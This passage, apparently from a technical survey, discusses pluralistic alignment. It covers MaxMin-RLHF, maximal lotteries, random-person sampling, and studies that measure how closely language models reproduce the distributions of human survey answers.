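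Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this rule into a training method. They first fit a reward model to each group by expectation-maximisation, assigning each annotator only to the group that fits best. They then train one policy, updating it at each step to raise the expected reward of the group for which it is currently lowest. They also prove that a policy trained on a single reward model for all groups falls further short of a group's best policy when that group is smaller and more distinctive.

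In the first MaxMin-RLHF experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. GPT-2 wrote positive but wordy reviews when trained with a single reward for all annotators, and reviews that were both positive and short when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment shows a neglected group gaining with little loss to the majority, but does not test a real conflict.

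The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2 and annotators simulated by GPT-4, with three pairs of opposed groups. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a universal reward predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's in the first pair. Across the three pairs, policies trained on the universal reward beat the untrained model by the minority's standards only 45% to 46% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for MaxMin-RLHF. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning MaxMin-RLHF's rewards from groups of equal size. When the universal reward was also learned from equal groups, MaxMin-RLHF led by 8, 2 and 3 points for the groups that had been minorities. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the smaller leads could be due to chance.

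A maximal lottery, which needs no scores, is a distribution over answers that no other distribution beats: if one draws an answer from each, the population prefers the lottery's answer at least half of the time. It is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, because any fixed choice would then be arbitrary. One can train a policy towards it by having the policy compete against versions of itself, a method called Nash learning from human feedback. According to the survey, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang showed that the maximal lottery has the smallest possible worst-case loss of average reward among rules that use anonymous comparisons. But it is not a way to match a population's spread of preferences, because when one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always gives that answer, so the sixty get A every time.

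Drawing a person at random and giving the answer they prefer matches the spread of preferences in the population, and gives everyone an equal chance of deciding. But if 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the person asking is independent of the person drawn, the answer suits the one asking only 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 52% of the time, whereas always writing A suits 60%. Distributional output is thus a poor substitute for steering when people want an answer for themselves. It is better suited to creative work that needs variety, or to predicting how a population would answer a survey.

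### Tests against human answers

Researchers have tested distributional output most directly in survey prediction, where the results depend on the measure. On a five-point scale, a population split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same mean as one in which everybody answers 3, so *Beyond Averages* (2026) scores the mean and the full distribution separately. Two measures of the full distribution can also disagree. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared language models with human experts in a security survey. The match looked close by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, but much worse for most models by a chi-square score. The models gave too much probability to rare answers, which raises the chi-square score sharply. Predicting 5% for an answer that 1% of people give adds 50 times as much to the score as predicting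 54% for one that 50% give.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can match the overall distribution and still misrepresent particular groups. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large second group choose A, a model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall 50% right. Similarly, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a baseline that shuffles the human answers at random among the respondents, which preserves the overall distribution but not who gave which answer. This baseline also helps in interpreting the paper's results on individuals, where the match varied strongly with how the model's answers were obtained.

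*AlignSurvey* (2025) reports low fidelity for general-purpose models. GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models, correctly predicted 46.6%, 53.4% and 32.8% of answers on three surveys. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised each figure by only about one point but improved the predicted distributions more. Their Wasserstein distance from the actual distributions, which measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, fell from 2.13 to 1.79 on the first survey, from 1.93 to 1.70 on the second and from 1.11 to 1.03 on the third.

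*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) is the work most similar to drawing a person. It has a language model generate personas and their perspectives to predict a distribution of opinions. Across four open models and two question sets, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several language models. It does not train on observed opinion distributions, so its personas are based on what the language model already associates with a demographic group, whereas a prototype is based on recorded choices. It also takes the distribution from first-token probabilities instead of sampling written answers.

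A language model may fail to sample correctly from a distribution even when it is given the probabilities. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), the prompt gives the probabilities of up to six options and asks for one draw. On two tasks, the error was 0.25 even at the best of four temperature settings, which control how random the sampling is. Training the model for this purpose reduced the error to 0.04 and 0.03. A system that draws a person from a fitted mixture avoids the problem, since an ordinary random number generator can make the draw before the language model writes anything.

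None of these survey tests fitted ideal points or a mixture of reward functions to people's choices, sampled from the fitted model, and compared the written answers with a population's. The calibrated sets of Halpern and colleagues come nearest, but that work used the reward functions to vote on existing answers. Multiple-choice surveys are also an easy case. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) adds 8,714 questions from the quiz show Family Feud, which people answer briefly in their own words. In one example, 49 of 100 respondents said magazines and 43 said newspapers. With answers of several paragraphs, a researcher would have to decide which texts count as the same answer before calculating the shares to match.
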